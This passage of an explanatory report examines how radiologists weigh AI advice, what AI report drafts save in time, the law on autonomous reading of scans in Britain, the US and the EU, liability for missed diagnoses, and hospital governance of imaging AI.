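Automation bias is only one way to misuse a machine's advice. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities for various findings, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The radiologist then gave a probability for each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists at another hospital supplied the reference answers.

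The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's and made them about 4% slower, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never received, improved their accuracy by 4%.

On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists using the AI did better when it gave a finding a low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened the readings of those who had been confident, often correctly, that nothing was there.

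Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a standard model of how people update their beliefs:

log-odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *w* × (radiologist's own log-odds)

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reader has *b* = *w* = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. Automation bias means that *b* is larger than *w*. For the radiologists in the experiment, *b* was smaller than *w*, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although it came from the same image they were reading.

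A radiologist can give an AI's score too little weight and still count the same evidence twice, as an invented case shows. She sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's score were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 4 and raise the chance to 50%. But most of the score comes from the same shadow, so it should multiply the odds by only 1.5, for a chance of 27%. The radiologist treats the score as independent but gives it half weight, which reduces the factor of 4 to its square root, 2. She arrives at 33%, which is still too high. If she orders a CT scan whenever the chance exceeds 30%, this patient gets a scan that the evidence doesn't justify.

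The harm to a radiologist's decisions comes from double counting evidence. Underweighting the AI's prediction could never make those decisions worse by itself, because the prediction still moves them in the right direction, but not far enough.

Agarwal's finding that radiologists give AI too little weight is compatible with Dratsch's finding that they readily follow wrong suggestions, because the two experiments measured different things. A radiologist can underweight AI over hundreds of cases and still get a particular case wrong because of the AI. Dratsch's radiologists also saw a ready-made grade, which is easy to adopt, while Agarwal's saw a probability. A report draft is closer to the ready-made grade. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment, also found that people underweight AI recommendations, so the neglect isn't peculiar to Agarwal's radiologists.

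The algorithm in this experiment dates from 2019, the main results cover two broad categories of finding, and the readers had no quota to meet. Double counting would do less harm with a much better AI, because readers who moved too far towards its answer would usually be moving towards the right one. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, co-founded a company that develops software to read scans, but the experiment could have produced a result much more favourable to such software than the one published.

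### How much time do drafts save, and who measured it?

Most published time savings come from people who built or sell the tool.

| Tool | Who measured | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern's X-ray drafts, in live use | The hospital team that built it | 15.5% |
| Northwestern's CT drafts, in live use | The same hospital's team | Nearly 25% |
| Chest X-ray drafts from a Korean company | Hospital researchers | About 25% |
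| Simulated drafts | Researchers with three readers | 24% |
| Drafts for eight million reports | A radiologist at a company that owns drafting software | 20% (CT), 31% (X-ray) |
| Harrison.ai's drafts | The vendor | 49% |
| NV-Reason-CT | Its developers | 50% |

Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes the Northwestern CT study, which covered 52,230 scans. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* says Eun Kyoung Hong led the Korean company's test on 756 chest X-rays. The figure of eight million reports comes from Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, as reported by Hall (2026) in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), readers' self-reported time per CT scan fell from 26 minutes to 13. The developers say accuracy and safety still need separate testing.

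The two highest figures come from a vendor and a developer. Most of the others fall between 15% and 31%, and a buyer should probably plan for a figure in that range. Some readers also slow down even when the average reader gets faster. Of the three readers in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), one nearly halved the time per report and another became 7% slower.

Faster reporting does no harm if the time saved is typing time. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) at Aachen's university hospital tracked readers' eyes to try to find out where the time is saved. Eight readers, all trainees or students, reported 35 chest X-rays in three ways: in free text, on a blank template, and on a template that AI had already filled in.

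| | Free text | Blank template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per X-ray | 88 | 37 | 25 |
| Eye movements over the image | 205 | 123 | 97 |
| Agreement with experts (κ, where 1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Readers searched the image about half as much with the AI-filled template as with free text, and agreed with the experts more, so a shorter look isn't necessarily worse. Most of the drop in searching came with the blank template, before any AI was involved, and the further drop with AI could be chance. But the AI on its own scored 0.81, so the readers' corrections made its answers worse on average, and their sign-off would have added nothing on the findings in this template. The template covered only five kinds of finding, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and had no box for a tumour. The results don't show whether readers who moved their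 eyes less would have noticed one, which matters because a human check is supposed to catch what the software wasn't built to find.

Northwestern's results from live use offer some reassurance. Colleagues reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 of 11,980 written without them. When working from drafts, they changed the equivalent of 31% of the words in a typical chest report and 63% in other reports, so they weren't just signing them.

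Later corrections reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If drafts had doubled the rate of serious errors from 3% to 6%, a simple comparison of 400 reports written with drafts and 400 written without them would have missed the increase almost half the time. Huang and colleagues didn't assign drafts at random, and most of the researchers have patent applications pending.

AI drafts contain mistakes for radiologists to catch. In a large study cited by *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers judged that AI drafts of chest X-ray reports had missed something in 18.5% of ratings, against 17.8% for reports by radiologists. If drafts are about as good as a radiologist's own work, a careful review could make the final report better than either, but a quick glance would barely improve the draft.

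These experiments measured what happens when people get help and set their own pace, without raising the number of scans that radiologists had to read. Hospitals that buy drafting software to clear a backlog will want radiologists to read more scans. iKang did increase the number its radiologists read, but it has published no error rates.

### Harder worklists, fewer normal scans

If software reports some normal scans without a radiologist, the scans left for radiologists are harder on average. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, the software removed 451, and the abnormal share of the remaining 549 rose from 10% to 18%. Suppose a normal X-ray takes one minute to read and an abnormal one takes four. The average reading time then rises from 78 seconds to 92, so removing 45% of the scans saves only 35% of the work. If a manager kept the old hourly target, radiologists would be short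 by an average of 14 seconds per scan.

Nash and colleagues expect reading lists with fewer normal scans to cause more fatigue and more errors. They also worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may lose confidence in calling one normal. Both concerns are inferences, and errors could instead fall, because a radiologist who expects disease in one scan out of five may look harder than one who expects it in one out of ten.

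Trainees could suffer more, because recognising a normal scan takes practice and is sometimes harder than spotting disease. Studies have found that beginners respond most strongly to AI, for better and worse. They gained the most speed and accuracy in Aachen, and wrong advice misled them most in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees who kept their grade but became more confident in it after seeing the AI's output mostly said that they trusted the AI over their own first judgment. But experience made no clear difference among the qualified radiologists who used the blood-clot detector.

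The claim that trainees who learn with AI drafts will become worse radiologists is still a prediction. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) accepts that radiologists can let some old skills go, as they did when CT and MRI arrived, but argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

Nash and colleagues suggest more breaks, mixing some normal scans back into the reading list at random, and teaching sets of normal scans for trainees. These measures would take little time. Returning a tenth of the 451 cleared X-rays to the list would use about 45 minutes of the seven and a half hours that clearing them saved.

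### Getting the benefit without the deference

In many studies, AI assistance helps radiologists find disease. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues found that assistance improved readers' performance, especially among less experienced readers, more consistently than AI alone outperformed them. They cite a pooled analysis of cancer imaging in which AI raised readers' sensitivity from 67% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%. Half of the pooled studies raised concerns about bias, and many used sets of scans in which cancer was far more common than in a hospital. Evidence from everyday practice also supports assistance. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that radiologists detected more brain aneurysms with an AI program, and MASAI's radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings.

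AI drafts can also improve junior radiologists' reports. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), those who worked from AI drafts scored 4.27 for agreement with expert reviewers, compared with 4.09 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist still finalised the reports.

One way to keep the AI's help while losing less independent judgment is to have the radiologist read the scan first. Under MASAI's protocol, radiologists read scans before seeing the software's marks, but not before seeing its risk score. Reading first leaves a record of the radiologist's own judgment, but in the X-ray feedback experiment it didn't stop people from switching to a wrong answer. In one part of Agarwal's experiment, radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The results showed no sign that the order affected accuracy.

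An AI-drafted report saves time because it is ready before the radiologist starts, so requiring the radiologist to record an opinion before opening it loses some of that saving. Rad AI's main product avoids this conflict by writing only the report's conclusion, after the radiologist has dictated the findings. The company puts the saving at about an hour in a nine-hour shift, or 11%, according to Imaging Technology News. Vendors of full drafts advertise much larger savings.

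Another approach is to show radiologists when the software is unreliable. In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Manisha Bahl of Harvard describes a system that sorts its mammogram results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group. Radiologists are instructed to rely on their own assessment for the uncertain group. Readers found 95% of cancers with this system, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% unaided, with no significant change in specificity.

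This targets the cases in which Agarwal's radiologists did worse with AI, which is a reason to expect it to work. The size of the gain is harder to believe, because the test set seems to have contained far more cancer than screening does. Unaided readers were wrong about a third of the mammograms they called negative, which suggests that about half of the set showed cancer, whereas fewer than one woman in 100 has it at screening. Bahl says the idea needs larger studies with more varied patients.

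Agarwal and colleagues go further and suggest dividing the scans between AI and radiologists. For most patients in their data, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who couldn't see the AI's prediction. A radiologist with AI was rarely the best choice. They assume that the AI costs nothing to run and that the specialists' consensus is correct. If radiologists properly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading, many more patients would be best served by a radiologist with AI, so better training could change the answer. Until then, their result supports letting the AI read some scans alone, as Katz wants, and having radiologists read others without it. A hospital that bought drafting software to save time on every scan would have to give up that saving on the scans where a draft is most likely to mislead.

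## Do law and liability keep a human reader in place?

A British hospital that let AI read some X-rays alone, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, would probably break the law. An American hospital couldn't buy software cleared to read scans alone, and letting AI read mammograms alone would break a federal statute. In the European Union, a company can get a certificate to sell such software, but national law may still require a hospital to use a human reader. None of these rules sets how long a human reader must look at the scan.

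### Britain requires a person, but not a radiologist

The British rule comes from radiation safety. X-rays carry a small risk of cancer, so under *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* a health professional must first judge that the benefit outweighs the harm. If nobody interprets the image, the patient has taken the risk for nothing. Regulation 12(9) therefore requires the employer to take steps to ensure that a "clinical evaluation" of each exposure is on record, meaning an interpretation of the outcome and its implications. Interpretation is a task for an "operator", defined as a person entitled to do it under the employer's procedures, who is responsible for it under regulation 10(4).

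The law bans autonomous software through its definitions, not by name. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* extended "equipment" to include software that "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation". An operator, by contrast, must be a person. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, an official taskforce has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a program can't be an operator.

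The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* (2024) states more bluntly that software may support clinical evaluation but "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance isn't binding, and only a court could settle the question. But a hospital would be unwise to ignore the guidance, because the Care Quality Commission, which enforces the regulations in England, takes the same view. Its *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* states that only trained human operators can be responsible for the evaluation.

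The operator doesn't have to be a radiologist, or even a doctor. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026), written with four other British bodies, gives the example of an emergency department where trained nurse practitioners and doctors interpret X-rays with the help of fracture software and record the result in the patient's notes. A hospital can therefore legally stop paying radiologists to read some emergency X-rays if somebody else with the right training reads them, and the cheapest legal reader may be a nurse practitioner with fracture software.

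The College tells these operators to evaluate the whole study, not just the regions the software highlights. The regulations don't include this instruction, but they do require hospitals to record which version of a program they use, and to test it before first use and at regular intervals. These requirements are useful because the mammography software's results changed so much between versions.

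MRI and ultrasound use no ionising radiation, so the regulations don't cover them. For these scans, the human reader's role depends on less binding rules, such as the Royal College of Radiologists' reporting standards, under which a named human author should verify anything AI has generated. Northern Ireland has its own radiation regulations and had not adopted the 2024 amendments by August 2026.

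### The right to a human decision

Data-protection law covers MRI and ultrasound as well as X-rays. When Nash and colleagues described it, Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation restricted decisions made by software alone that significantly affected a person. They counted a diagnosis as such a decision and concluded that hospitals would have to let patients opt out of autonomous reports.

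A section of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Organisations can now make many more decisions by software alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and offer meaningful human intervention, as Burges Salmon's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025* explains.

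The change helps hospitals much less than other organisations. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes that the stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health data. A hospital that wanted software to report scans on its own would generally need either each patient's explicit consent or legal authority backed by a substantial public interest. A woman booking a screening appointment might be able to consent, but an unconscious patient in an emergency department could not.

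These rules also depend on whether the human involvement is meaningful, a test that the radiation regulations don't include. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that defines "meaningful". A report that a radiologist signed after a twenty-second glance might count as an automated decision if the definition is strict, whereas any signature would be enough to avoid this if it is loose.

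### What Britain may change

In 2026 a government commission reviewed how Britain regulates medical AI. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 people and organisations who responded to its call for evidence thought the current framework insufficient. They chose to respond, so they may not be typical. The commission published its recommendations in September, and in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), the government accepted all 44 of them. (The MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices.)

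The commission seems to expect some software to make decisions alone eventually. HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports a proposal that oversight of such systems should "mirror" how the health service assesses its professionals. The commission also wants staged authorisation, in which hospitals that are ready for a new product use it under extra controls while they gather evidence. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares this to the plates British learner drivers display.

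A device authorised in this way still couldn't report X-rays alone unless ministers also changed the radiation regulations. Nash and colleagues want the professions, industry and regulators to agree what level of safety would justify an amendment. Patients may be harder to persuade. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, told Healthcare Management that patients want AI to support clinicians rather than replace them.

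### America has several overlapping rules

The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, and the maker may market it only for that use. But the FDA doesn't license hospitals or doctors, and federal law generally leaves practitioners free to use a legal device in other ways. The FDA's refusal to clear autonomous products therefore mainly restricts sellers. A hospital that bought software for marking scans and stopped having anyone read them would more likely conflict with rules on payment, hospital records and medical licensing. Medicare, for example, requires the practitioner who interprets a scan in a hospital to sign the report.

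The FDA loosened its policy slightly in January 2026. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that software that analyses images directly is still a regulated device. But software that works from a radiologist's written findings can now be exempt from regulation, even if it recommends a specific diagnosis. To qualify, it must let the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption therefore assumes that the professional is attentive, but Bill Lotter of Harvard Medical School told Carey that they could still fail to catch a wrong recommendation.

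Mammograms have their own law, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, which requires a qualified physician to interpret them. The FDA's regulations under the Act require that physician to have a state licence and specialised training, and to read at least 960 mammograms every two years. A centre can't legally offer mammograms without a certificate, which it can lose by breaking these rules.

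This is a serious problem for Mitchell Katz's plan to have radiologists check only the abnormal mammograms. Mammograms are the scans for which rule-out makes the most financial sense, but they are also where federal law most explicitly protects the human reader's role. Even if regulators cleared the software, Congress would probably have to amend the Act.

New York's main obstacle is its licensing law. The state's Education Law, like similar laws in other states, defines the practice of medicine to include diagnosing disease and reserves it for licensed people, and software can't hold a licence. Still, laboratories routinely issue blood counts that no doctor has checked, and clinics use the LumineticsCore retina test without an eye specialist. Lawmakers or regulators could likewise treat a machine's reading of an X-ray as a test result that the treating doctor uses to make the diagnosis.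 If New York did this, Katz might be able to have software report some scans, though not mammograms, once the FDA had cleared it.

Many of the state bills on medical AI do not address reading scans. AuntMinnie's *ACR tracks wave of state radiology AI legislation* describes seven that would restrict how insurers use AI to approve care or process claims. One, in Alabama, became law in April 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026). Laws of this kind typically let software approve a treatment but allow only a clinician to refuse one. Rule-out in radiology reverses this arrangement, because software alone issues the result that may end a patient's care, while a human reads the scans of patients who will probably get more care.

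Two other bills in AuntMinnie's report concern care itself. A California bill would require providers to disclose the AI they use with patients and would strengthen accountability for harm. An Iowa bill would set up licensing for "autonomous service providers", which could eventually give software a legal status of its own. As of March 2026, the Iowa bill had passed only a subcommittee.

### In Europe, a certificate is not permission to stop reading

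A company needs a CE mark to sell a product like ChestLink in the European Union, and it gets the mark after an approved outside body has checked the device. ChestLink is in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. The mark lets the company sell the software for its stated purpose, but it doesn't determine who may interpret a scan.

A 2013 European directive on radiation, which Britain's regulations also implement, partly governs that question. It requires every medical exposure to take place under the clinical responsibility of a doctor or other qualified health professional, and this responsibility includes evaluating the result. Each member state has written the directive into its own law. Oxipit may have been referring to the Dutch version when it blamed Dutch law for Leiden's hospital still having people check its results.

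Oxipit also blamed the European AI Act, but less convincingly. The Act treats most diagnostic software as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its results and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to competent staff. None of this clearly requires a doctor to validate every scan, and a hospital might comply by monitoring the software and checking a sample. By contrast, the Act explicitly requires people to confirm each result in remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

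The oversight duty also doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.

### The American College of Radiology's draft law

The American College of Radiology, the professional body for U.S. radiologists, wants state legislators to require a human reader. Its *Model Legislative Language* (2024) is a working draft in four parts.

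The first part defines three terms. An "imaging AI device" is one whose outputs "enhance and support" the interpretation of images. A "qualified end-user" is a licensed physician who is trained to use the device and could interpret the images without it. A "deployer" is the hospital, practice or other facility that puts the device into service. The maker of a fully autonomous reader could argue that the first definition doesn't cover its product, because the product replaces interpretation rather than supporting it.

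The second definition excludes many people who now use such software. A cardiologist who reads heart scans would qualify, because the College doesn't insist on a radiologist. But the nurse practitioners in the British example would not, and neither would many of the general practitioners who staff emergency services in the Algarve. The draft's alternative version, which covers AI devices throughout medicine, requires a physician who could perform the same procedure unaided. Under that version, a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs could no longer use LumineticsCore, a test intended for such doctors' clinics.

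The second part requires hospitals to use devices according to FDA rules and allows only qualified end-users to use them. This would close the gap the FDA leaves, because a hospital that used an assistive product without a reader would itself be breaking state law.

The third part, the main safeguard, requires a qualified end-user to review "all relevant" data from the device for accuracy and validate it before anyone makes a decision about a patient's care. In the Rajpurkars' example of a woman with a torn bowel at 2:17 a.m., the emergency doctor couldn't act on the software's warning until a qualified physician had confirmed it. That wait could delay her antibiotics by hours. A better rule would let doctors start urgent treatment on the software's warning but require a human read before they send a patient home.

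The same clause may also require too little. The physician must validate the device's output "in accordance with deployer-documented policies and procedures", so each hospital decides what a review involves. The draft does not require the physician to examine the scan independently, and a hospital could write a policy that allows the physician to validate the output after a brief look at the software's report.

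The third part also requires that physicians be free to overrule the device without pressure from the hospital to ignore their judgment. A daily quota might not count as such pressure, even if it leaves physicians no time to disagree with the device. Hospitals must regularly evaluate the device, correct any problems, and record how often physicians overrule it. From that record, hospitals could see a change like the drop in rejections of the blood-clot detector's flags, but not the reason for it.

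The fourth part sets out the hospital's quality assurance duties. The hospital must have a group oversee its AI, keep a list of its devices, choose them through a careful process, monitor them continuously and train users. Where feasible, it must also send data to a registry run by a national specialty society. The College runs such a registry, which would gain participants under the law.

### Would radiologists ever accept software working alone?

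In 2020, after an FDA workshop on AI in imaging, the College and the Radiological Society of North America asked the agency to hold off on autonomous products. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* quotes the letter by their chairs, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty. They argued that scanners and imaging methods differ between hospitals, that published research often found that algorithms performed poorly in mixed patient populations, and that nobody had a reliable way to make sure an algorithm kept working over time. They thought an acceptable level of safety was "a long way off".

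Fleishon and Haffty wanted the FDA to wait until supervised AI was in wider use and had a documented record of safety and effectiveness. Six years later, the first condition is arguably met, with more than a thousand radiology devices authorised. The second is not, since researchers have tested hardly any of them for their effect on patients' health.

They also proposed starting with software that looks for chronic conditions, such as emphysema or weak bones, on scans taken for other reasons and sends what it finds straight to the patient's care team. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but their findings get buried in the report. Starting here is sensible for safety because a patient whose condition the software misses is no worse off than today. It also takes no paid reads away from radiologists, and Fooken and colleagues' model predicts that they would support AI of that kind.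 The proposal is therefore weak evidence of the proposers' motives.

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has published position statements on autonomous and generative AI. Its president, John Slavotinek, says in AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* that AI can free up specialists' time and end backlogs, and asks members to supervise it closely. Other bodies have not ruled out autonomous use. AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI* describes a joint paper that includes methods for judging whether a tool might be suitable for it.

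### Who answers for a missed diagnosis?

When software assists a radiologist, the radiologist is responsible for the report. Nash and colleagues note that makers typically state in their instructions that the professional is responsible for every decision made with the device. A patient who sues over a missed cancer will therefore usually sue the radiologist, the hospital or both. The patient can also try to sue the maker, but would have to explain why the software was at fault when a doctor made the final decision.

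This arrangement suits software makers and hospitals better than radiologists. A radiologist working to a quota is legally responsible for the software's mistakes as well as their own, but didn't choose the software and may not have set the pace.

If no radiologist reads the scan, this answer no longer works. Nash and colleagues found no established framework for errors by autonomous AI. Some would hold the maker responsible, and others the hospital that chose to use it. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their failures and carry insurance, and the company behind LumineticsCore has said it does. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, so a hospital would need a similar promise from its vendor or have to bear the risk itself. In Britain, Browne Jacobson expects the same taskforce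 to issue a legal statement on who is liable for harm caused by AI.

A 2024 European Union directive on product liability treats software as a product and requires its maker to compensate people injured by a defect, even if the maker wasn't careless. A court can presume a defect where the technology makes one too hard to prove. The rules cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient might then find it easier to win against a software company than against a radiologist, who is normally liable only for negligence. But the patient must still establish a defect, and a program that misses 1% of abnormal scans isn't obviously defective if its maker disclosed that rate.

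### What mock jurors decided

In American malpractice cases, a jury often decides whether the radiologist was careless. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) gave about 1,300 adults a short description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that AI had also missed it, some read that AI had found it, and others read nothing about AI.

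| | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The mock jurors judged a radiologist much more harshly for overruling a correct AI warning. They were not clearly more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. Jurors who were also told how often the AI was wrong, for example that half of its warnings were false alarms, were more lenient.

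These results give radiologists a legal reason to accept the software's warnings, in addition to any automation bias. If a radiologist dismisses 20 flags and one was a real bleed, a jury will hear about that one and see from the software's record that the flag was correct. If the radiologist accepts all 20, 19 patients get unnecessary tests but are unlikely to sue. Fear of lawsuits could therefore reduce missed disease but increase false alarms. It doesn't make radiologists look harder at scans the software has marked normal, where a human check matters most.

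The participants read a summary and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. They also judged only human readers, so the experiment doesn't show how a jury would treat a hospital where nobody read the scan. The patient's lawyer would probably argue that someone should have.

An older experiment suggests that jurors also care about ordinary practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who harmed a patient by choosing the wrong dose of a drug. Participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. If human reading of scans remains standard, jurors may see a hospital that abandons it as careless, even if its software is accurate.

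### Are damages large enough to change a hospital's choice?

Under the earlier decision rule, a hospital keeps the human reader if its expected loss from extra misses exceeds what it would save by dropping the reader. The loss per miss, *L*, was an assumed $40,000. The table shows how high *L* would have to be for the hospital to keep the human reader in four of the earlier examples, if dropping the reader adds 3 misses per 10,000 scans.

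| | Saved per scan | Loss per miss needed to keep the human |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-out that clears 45% of scans | $7 | $23,000 |
| Rule-out that clears 90% of scans | $16 | $53,000 |
| No human read, by day | $18 | $60,000 |
| No human read, small hospital at night | $380 | $1,270,000 |

Actual losses may be lower than any of these. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined patients' records from New York hospitals in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. If a hospital paid claims from 2% of patients with a missed cancer, at a cost of $1 million each including legal costs, it would lose an average of $20,000 per miss. That share would have to be 6% for the losses to give a daytime hospital a reason to keep its radiologists. The study is old and covers all kinds of hospital injury. Patients with a missed cancer may sue more often, because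 the earlier scan is still on file and another doctor can point to the tumour on it.

Damages could matter more for a hospital that now buys its reads from an outside company. When that company's radiologist misses something, the company's insurer usually pays much of the cost. If the hospital replaces the company with software whose reads no one checks, it may be liable for every miss, not just the additional ones. Suppose the radiologists miss 5 cases in 10,000 and the software misses 8. At $20,000 per miss, liability for all 8 would cost the hospital $16 a scan, nearly as much as the $18 it saves. This assumes that the company had paid the entire cost before and that the software vendor pays none of it now.

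Making the software company pay injured patients wouldn't necessarily change the hospital's choice. In the earlier example, unchecked AI reads still cost less than human ones when their price included the company's expected losses. The total amount patients collect affects the choice more than who pays it.

No plausible level of damages would make the small hospital keep a human reader at night. Dropping the reader adds only 3 misses per 10,000 scans, so patients as a group don't need damages to prevent it. But the hospital would also drop the reader if the software were much worse.

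Unlike a lawsuit, a prohibition can be enforced against a hospital without proof that a patient was harmed. A centre that let software clear mammograms alone could lose its certificate and, with it, all its income from mammography. For now, these rules do much more than the threat of lawsuits to keep a human reader in place.

### Does mandatory review protect patients or incomes?

Mandatory review guarantees radiologists work, whether or not patients still benefit from it. In Fooken and colleagues' model, a payer can end up requiring more human reads than patients need in order to keep providers' support. The American College of Radiology's draft has no provision for ending the review, which fits the suspicion that the requirement protects radiologists' work. A hospital whose software had outperformed its own radiologists for ten years would still have to pay a physician to validate every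 result.

The British rule is harder to explain as protection for radiologists. It came out of radiation safety, and it lets a hospital give the work to radiographers, nurses or other doctors. If the American draft were meant only to ensure that a competent person looks at the scan, it could allow this too. The College could reply that a nurse who reads ankle X-rays isn't competent to check software on an abdominal CT scan. That is a good reason to set different requirements for different scans, but not to exclude everyone who isn't a physician.

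Radiologists' best argument is that AI software performs differently at different sites, as Fleishon and Haffty wrote in 2020. Later studies support this. Kelly and colleagues had to adjust their mammography software after connecting it to working screening services, and AI in radiology has generally done worse on data from new sources. An FDA clearance based on one set of hospitals therefore can't show that the software is safe to use unchecked at another.

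But radiologists vary too, as their responses to the blood-clot detector showed, and no law requires a second person to check each of them. Variation between sites justifies human review until a hospital has tested the software on its own patients, and again whenever its scanners or the software change, but it doesn't justify reviewing every scan forever. Legislators could require a human read by default and let a regulator lift the requirement for one type of scan at one hospital once the results there were good enough. An 18-bed hospital would struggle to produce such results, so it would probably have to keep its human reader longest, although it has the most trouble finding one.

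## Which safeguards could stop cost from overriding verification?

A law could require a person to read every scan, but the reads would cost the same even if they no longer helped patients, and the law wouldn't stop readers from only glancing at the scans. Other safeguards are cheaper but narrower. Some measure how often the software misses disease, some change who pays for checking, and others ensure that patients and their doctors know when no person has read a scan.

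### A rulebook without inspectors

In May 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter (the College's term for formal guidance) on AI in imaging. The College wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, a body for people who work on radiology's computer systems. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) describes the parameter as the first of its kind.

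The ACR version that went to the council starts with a governance group that chooses software, oversees its testing and can withdraw it. The group needs at least one doctor who reads images, plus people from areas such as IT and compliance. A product's maker can't take part in decisions about it, and a radiologist who requests a product should step aside when the group decides on it. The minutes should record which risks the group accepted and what would make it withdraw the product.

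The hospital or practice also keeps an inventory of its AI products, with the version, intended use and test results of each. This matters because two versions of the same mammography software can miss very different numbers of cancers. Before using a product, the practice tests it on its own scans, from a range of machines and with good and poor image quality, against a pass mark set in advance. This can reveal software that performs worse at a new hospital, although the parameter doesn't specify how many scans a test needs.

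The practice then monitors the software continuously. It logs each time a radiologist accepts or rejects the software's result, compares its figures with a national registry, and decides who can switch the software off. A weaker version from ACR, apparently an earlier draft, called for some way of monitoring, made tracking of radiologists' responses optional, and had no rules for stopping use of the software. It also allowed any licensed practitioner able to interpret the images to use the software, while the later version requires a physician. The stricter monitoring clearly helps patients, but the physician requirement helps them only if other trained readers are worse at checking software. That requirement also protects physicians' work.

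The hospital or practice pays for all of this, and nobody has to comply. The College calls its parameters educational and warns against treating them as a legal standard. Practices that follow these steps can earn a badge called ARCH-AI, but Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) report in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* that the College awards it to organisations that attest to having the right procedures. Two of the three work for the College, the third helps lead its informatics work, and they describe the criteria as intentionally not prescriptive. A hospital under financial pressure could keep the badge while letting the committee become largely inactive.

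The parameter also assumes that a physician is still reading the scans. It recommends that a hospital not store the software's results permanently until a qualified physician has included them in a report. It therefore offers little guidance to a hospital that wants software to report normal scans on its own.

### Can a small hospital comply?

The parameter lets one person fill several roles and lets a hospital borrow people for some of them from a larger system, a regional group or a vendor. Even so, an 18-bed hospital could struggle to staff the governance group. If its only radiologist requests a product and then steps aside from evaluating it, as the parameter recommends, the hospital has to borrow another radiologist. Borrowing help from the vendor is easier, but the vendor would then be testing its own product.

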